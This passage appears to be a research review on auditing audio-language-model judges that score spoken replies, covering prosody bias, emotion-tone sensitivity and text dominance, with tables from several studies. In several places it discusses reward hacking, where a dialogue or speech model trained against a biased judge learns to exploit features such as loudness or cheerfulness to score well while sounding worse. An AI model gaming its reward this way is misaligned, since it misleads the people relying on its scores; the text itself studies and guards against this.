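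These figures don't show whether the judges made mistakes, because a safety judge should sometimes respond to a threatening tone. People rated some of the dialogues, but not matched versions with different prosody, so there is no human standard for how large the shift should be. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers made the matched clips. Sensitivity and specificity summarize many dialogues, so neither shows whether a gentle voice made a harmful sentence seem safer.

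Another check in the same paper is easier to interpret. The researchers took safe, already synthetic dialogues and used a text-to-speech system to regenerate one turn with the same words and intended emotion. Average safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 for all three judges, whether they received audio alone or audio with a transcript. A speech recognizer transcribed the new audio about as accurately as the original. The increase is small but has no obvious justification. It suggests that a score for content can depend on which system produced the speech.

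### The missing test of warmth and correctness

No published audit appears to vary how warm a reply sounds while asking a judge whether the reply is correct or helpful. Two studies come close. *AudioJudge* asks about helpfulness and accuracy and tells the judge to ignore the voice, but it assigns voices to replies at random, which doesn't isolate warmth. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) has a judge score the helpfulness of replies to users who ask the same question in different accents, but the judge reads those replies as text.

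The missing audit would not be difficult to run. A developer could take correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and have each one spoken in every delivery, as in the earlier design. Factual questions are the best place to start because the right answer is known. When judges score helpfulness instead, a warm voice might deserve some credit, for example if the user is frightened.

In the first comparison, the judge would hear flat and warm versions of the same answer and choose the more accurate one. Because the content is identical, a judge that ignores prosody should choose the warm version at a rate of 0.5. With 400 pairs, the standard error of this rate is at most 0.5 / √400 = 0.025, so the audit could detect a shift to about 0.55.

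The second comparison would pair correct answers in a flat voice with incorrect ones in a warm voice. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when both voices are flat, but only 80% when the incorrect answer is warm. Warmth would then have lowered the judge's accuracy by ten percentage points. This comparison matters more for training, because a judge could prefer the warmer of two identical answers without warmth ever outweighing a factual error.

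### What an audit can change

Huo and colleagues recommend setting clips to the same loudness and trimming silence at the ends before judging, unless those properties are part of the question. This is always sensible when judging content, but it can remove evidence needed to judge delivery. For example, if a parent with a sleeping baby asks for a quiet voice, matching the loudness of the replies hides which one complied. Playing every pair in both orders deals with position bias, but it leaves fewer usable verdicts because some reverse when the order changes.

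An audit can also give a developer reason to reject a judge or to have it score content from an accurate transcript instead of audio. Huo and colleagues released their stimuli, prompts and analysis scripts as SpeechJudgeAudit, so developers can run the same tests on other judges. They should repeat the audit after changing a judge's underlying model. Sayyad and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked recordings about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored several qualities much lower than people did.

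These tests don't repair the reward by themselves. An average preference for happy speech doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, and subtracting a fixed amount from every happy reply's score would also penalize replies whose tone suited the user. The tests also cover only the properties the developer thought to check. If the developer equalizes loudness but the judge still rewards another feature, reinforcement learning can exploit that feature instead. The dialogue model's voice also changes during training, so a judge that passed on the original clips may fail on later ones.

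Correcting a judge's preference for certain prosody requires changing the reward model or the evidence it receives. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to make text reward models less dependent on surface features, and its measurement could also be used for speech. The method rewrites the winning answer in a different style with the same meaning, then records how much its lead over the losing answer changes and whether it still wins. Suppose that a correct answer in a warm voice scores 2.0 and an incorrect one scores 1.5. If a flat voice lowers the correct answer's score to 1.7, its lead shrinks but it still wins. If the score falls to 1.3, it loses, and the developer has found a specific error that training should correct. One way to correct it is to penalize score differences between matched recordings, as described earlier for reward models.

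A biased judge can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues used SpeechJudge-GRM as a reward for a text-to-speech model, people judged the trained model's speech more natural by 0.25 points on a comparison scale, and the share of clips that read the text accurately rose from 84% to 90%. Neither measure would show whether the model had learned to speak louder, so people should also listen to samples from the trained model. *RRPO* (2025), which tries to make rewards for emotional speech harder to exploit, relies mainly on this kind of check, because a model that has exploited its reward can earn a high score while sounding worse to people. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 test sentences for emotion and naturalness.

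## Testing whether judges use tone when it should matter

A developer could avoid favoring loud or cheerful voices by choosing a judge that ignores sound. That judge would pass the invariance test because changing the voice couldn't change its content score. But it couldn't distinguish an angry user from a sad one by voice, so it couldn't use that difference to score the reply that suits the user's mood higher.

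In the following invented example, a user says "They gave my shift to someone else", once angrily and once sadly. The judge has to choose between two replies:

- Reply A: "Without even asking you? Let's work out what to say to your manager."
- Reply B: "I'm sorry, I know you were counting on it. Do you want to talk?"

A suits the angry recording and B suits the sad one. A judge that uses only the words has the same information both times, so it chooses A with the same probability, p, for each recording. Its accuracy is

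(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%

whatever the value of p. Better taste in replies can't raise this figure, because neither reply is better until the judge takes the user's tone into account.

Unlike the invariance test, which varies how the reply sounds, this test varies how the user sounds. The user's tone can affect what the reply should say, so a good content score may change.

### Eleven judges and 189 sentences

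In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) built 189 items of this kind from emotionally neutral sentences. A text-to-speech system spoke each sentence with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness or surprise and sadness. For each emotion, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reply that acknowledged the emotion without naming it, and another system voiced the replies.

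The team used the items in two formats. In the one-recording format, the judge hears one version of the sentence and chooses between the two replies, which gives 378 judgments. In the matching format, the judge hears both versions and pairs each with a reply. Guessing scores 50% in either format.

A harder set contains 1,000 instances with one recording each, made from 500 pairs of conversations that average about ten turns. The words are the same within each pair, but the user becomes upset at a different point. In one pair, the assistant can't find a cheap seafood restaurant and later gives an unclear answer about whether a guest house has clean bathrooms. The right reply apologizes for not finding a restaurant if the user sounds stressed from that point onwards, and for the unclear answer if the stress begins only after it.

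The table gives accuracy in percent. For single sentences, the judge's instructions were to consider only the tone of voice. For conversations, they were to work out when and why the user's emotion changed.

| Judge | Sentence: one recording | Sentence: matching | Conversation: one recording | Conversation: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
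| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Voxtral-Small | 53.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 48.7 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9 | 46.1 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |

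Only the Gemini models did well at matching, and all four of them did much worse with one recording. Most of the other judges were near chance in both formats. The instruction to focus on tone also mattered. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with one recording was 55.2%, so a developer who only asked which reply was better would have learned almost nothing about the user's mood.

### Why matching is easier

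Matching gives the judge two recordings, which explains only part of the gap. If errors on the two were independent and roughly normal, using both recordings would raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 65% to about 71%, not 91%.

A general preference for one of the replies could explain more of it. Suppose the judge scores A above B by b + t when the user is angry and by b − t when the user is sad. Here b is the judge's preference for A regardless of tone, and t is the effect of the tone. If b = 2 and t = 0.5, A leads by 2.5 for the angry user and by 1.5 for the sad one. The judge chooses A both times and is right half the time. In the matching format, the correct pairing beats the reverse by

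(b + t) − (b − t) = 2t = 1

The general preference cancels out, so even a slight sensitivity to tone is enough.

Miller and colleagues checked whether one reply in each pair was better regardless of tone. A language model rated the wording, and the two replies typically differed by one point out of 5 on relevance and on naturalness. The team considers this balanced enough not to mislead a judge. But a one-point difference could easily outweigh a judge's weak response to tone, so differences in wording could still explain the judges' choices.

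The distinction matters for training because GRPO compares several replies to the same recording of the user, so a judge's general preference for certain replies doesn't cancel out.

### Hearing the emotion, choosing the reply, and doing both

A wrong choice could mean that the judge misheard the emotion or that it didn't know which reply suits that emotion. Miller and colleagues tested for each problem separately. They played the judge the recording and asked which of two named emotions the speaker expressed. To test the choice of reply without relying on hearing, they gave the judge a transcript labeled with the correct emotion. They then compared both results with the judge's original choice from the recording.

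They also ran a staged version, in which the judge received a transcript labeled with its own earlier guess at the emotion. The table shows accuracy on single sentences for six of the judges:

| Judge | Names the emotion | Chooses a reply when told the emotion | Chooses from the recording | Chooses using its own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
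| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.4 | 84.7 | 47.1 | 52.6 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni mostly failed at recognizing the emotion. The Gemini models often identified both the emotion and the suitable reply correctly in separate tests, yet chose the wrong reply from the recording. This happened on 26% of all items for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong reply on 26% of the items where it had passed both separate tests. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, the figure was 51%, about what guessing would produce.

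Some of these failures are probably not real lapses, because each test has only two options and a judge can pass by luck. If Gemini 3 Pro either recognizes an emotion or guesses, a score of 76.5% means that it recognized the emotion on 53% of items and guessed right on another 23.5%. It would go on to fail about half of the items it guessed right, or 12% of the total, which accounts for much of its 19%. The same estimate is only 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11% for Gemini 3 Flash, so luck doesn't explain most of their failures.

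The staged results are better evidence because they include the judge's wrong guesses as well as its correct ones. Writing down its own guess at the emotion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 18 points, though some of that gain may have come from reading the replies instead of hearing them. The judge also chose between two named emotions, whereas in ordinary use it would have to identify the emotion without being given options. Since judges tend to follow a supplied emotion label, a wrong guess will usually lead to a wrong choice.

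In the longer conversations, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had more trouble choosing the right reply than recognizing the user's emotion. It identified the emotion correctly on 88.9% of turns but chose the right reply only 61.9% of the time. Giving it the correct emotion for every turn raised that to only 70.3%. The judge also has to work out which event upset the user, and a better audio encoder wouldn't help with that.

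### How reliable the labels are

The correct answers come from how the team made the items, not from a listener vote, so five people each judged 50 items from each set in the one-recording format. They scored 88% to 92% on the conversations but 62% to 100% on the single sentences.

The perfect score shows that a careful listener can solve the single-sentence items. The listener who scored 62% on 50 items may have been guessing, since the 95% interval is about 48% to 74%. The lowest scores came from people who weren't native English speakers, and Miller and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to tone varies with a listener's background. Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% is near the bottom of the human range. The conversation labels are more reliable, and on those the best judge scored 54.5% with one recording, far below every person tested.

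The team also repeated the single-sentence tests with recordings of human actors speaking the users' lines. They sorted each judge's results by which of the three tasks it passed. The share of items in each category closely matched the share for synthetic speech, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every model tested, so synthetic voices are unlikely to have caused the failures. The close match is slightly surprising because the team had switched to synthetic speech after finding that the actors often sounded ambiguous. Matching shares also don't show that a judge failed on the same items in both tests.

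### When the words and the voice disagree

The sentences in that audit were emotionally neutral. Real users often use words that suggest an emotion, and a model that relies on those words will miss when the speaker's tone contradicts them.

In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) had three text-to-speech systems speak 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. They told four audio-language models to ignore the meaning and name the voice's emotion. When a sentence named an emotion outright, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models answered with that emotion 80% to 100% of the time. They named the voice's emotion 25% to 29% of the time.

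Guessing among four options would produce that result, but so would following the words. Each sentence's words match its voice in one recording out of four, so a model that always named the emotion in the words would score exactly 25%. A classifier trained only on the sound of speech scored 48% to 53% on the same clips, so the recordings did contain usable evidence of the emotion in the voice.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, used these clips to test seven models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. The models answered in their own words, and a language model sorted the answers into those that matched the voice, those that matched the misleading text, and others. The table shows how often the seven models named the voice's emotion:

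| Source of the misleading information | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| The speaker's words | 0.4–14.6% |
| A false description in the prompt | 1.3–25.9% |
| Both | 0–3.4% |

GPT-4o-Audio was an extreme case. When the speaker's words conflicted with the voice, it named the emotion in the words 65% of the time, and most of its other answers were vague or wrong in another way. When the prompt also included a false description, it followed the text 99.7% of the time. When the prompt stated the correct emotion, it was right 93.6% of the time, so it wasn't simply refusing to discuss emotions.

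The emotion labels in this test are weak, which makes the models' low scores harder to interpret. People who heard a sample of the clips and chose from a list agreed with the emotion label only 51.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.4% on clips where at least three annotators agreed with each other. The models still did much worse, but some of their errors were on voices that people also found hard to read. People identified the speaker's age and gender perfectly, so those labels are much more reliable. Four of the seven models named age and gender correctly in more than half of the clips where only the words were misleading, so those four make some use of the voice.

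Xiong and colleagues reused existing clips for emotion, so their result is not independent confirmation. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested six models on recordings of actors paired with text that contradicted the voice. The models followed the text in 69% to 99% of conflicts about emotion, but in 21% to 65% of those about sarcasm.

Such conflicts also occur without an experimenter creating them. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured the difference between the emotion in the words and the emotion in the voice, using scripted, television and spontaneous speech. A bigger difference made errors more likely in all three types of speech whenever the model received the audio. They also cite research showing that human listeners often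 give the voice more weight than the words.

Information about tone is often present inside the model. In *Represented but Ignored*, the researchers could read a speaker's tone from a model's late internal states in 8 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, but in 7 of those 8, the model's answers made only partial use of it. DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's internal state towards "angry" raised the share of angry clips it recognized from 37% to 100%. In some of these tests, however, a strong enough push also changed correct answers on other clips, so the technique is not ready as a repair.

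These findings are encouraging for trained reward models, all four of which start from Qwen2.5-Omni. Labeled examples may teach such a model to use information it already has. But the examples have to make tone necessary, because if sad voices in the training data always come with sad words, the model can learn the right answers from the words alone.

### Before using a delivery score as a reward

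A delivery score based on the words would reward the same voice for every user who says the same thing. Reinforcement learning would then push the dialogue model towards using one voice in every situation, probably a loud or cheerful one if the judge favors those.

The audit by Miller and colleagues is a good first check, but their replies differ in wording as well as in voice. A judge could do well by finding the words that suit the user's mood while ignoring how the reply sounds. Testing a delivery score requires one reply, such as "Okay, I've moved your appointment to Friday", spoken in a gentle voice and a bright one to both a sad user and a happy user. The measure of fit is

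(gentle − bright, for the sad user) − (gentle − bright, for the happy user)

If a judge gives the gentle voice 4 and the bright voice 2 for the sad user, then 3 and 4 for the happy user, the gentle voice's score minus the bright voice's is 2 for the sad user and −1 for the happy user. The result is 2 − (−1) = 3. A judge that gives the bright voice one more point for both users gets −1 − (−1) = 0. The developer should check with human listeners that the two voices suit different users.

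If the judge fails this test with one recording but succeeds at matching, the developer may still be able to use it. Miller and colleagues treat matching as a diagnostic, because a judge in ordinary use has only one version of the user's speech. In training, however, the developer can produce each prompt in two tones, collect a reply to each, and reward the dialogue model when the judge matches each reply to the right prompt. Nobody appears to have tried this with spoken replies. The model might learn to exaggerate, since a theatrical sob is easier to match to a sad user than a gentle voice. Requiring the same words in both replies would at least prevent the model from earning the reward by naming the user's emotion.

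Using the judge's own guess at the user's emotion is simpler and works with ordinary prompts. A content judge can take the user's mood into account by reading that guess alongside the two transcripts, though a delivery judge still has to hear the replies. When the delivery judge's guess is uncertain, it is safer to give every reply in the group the same delivery score, because that score then doesn't affect which reply the training favors.
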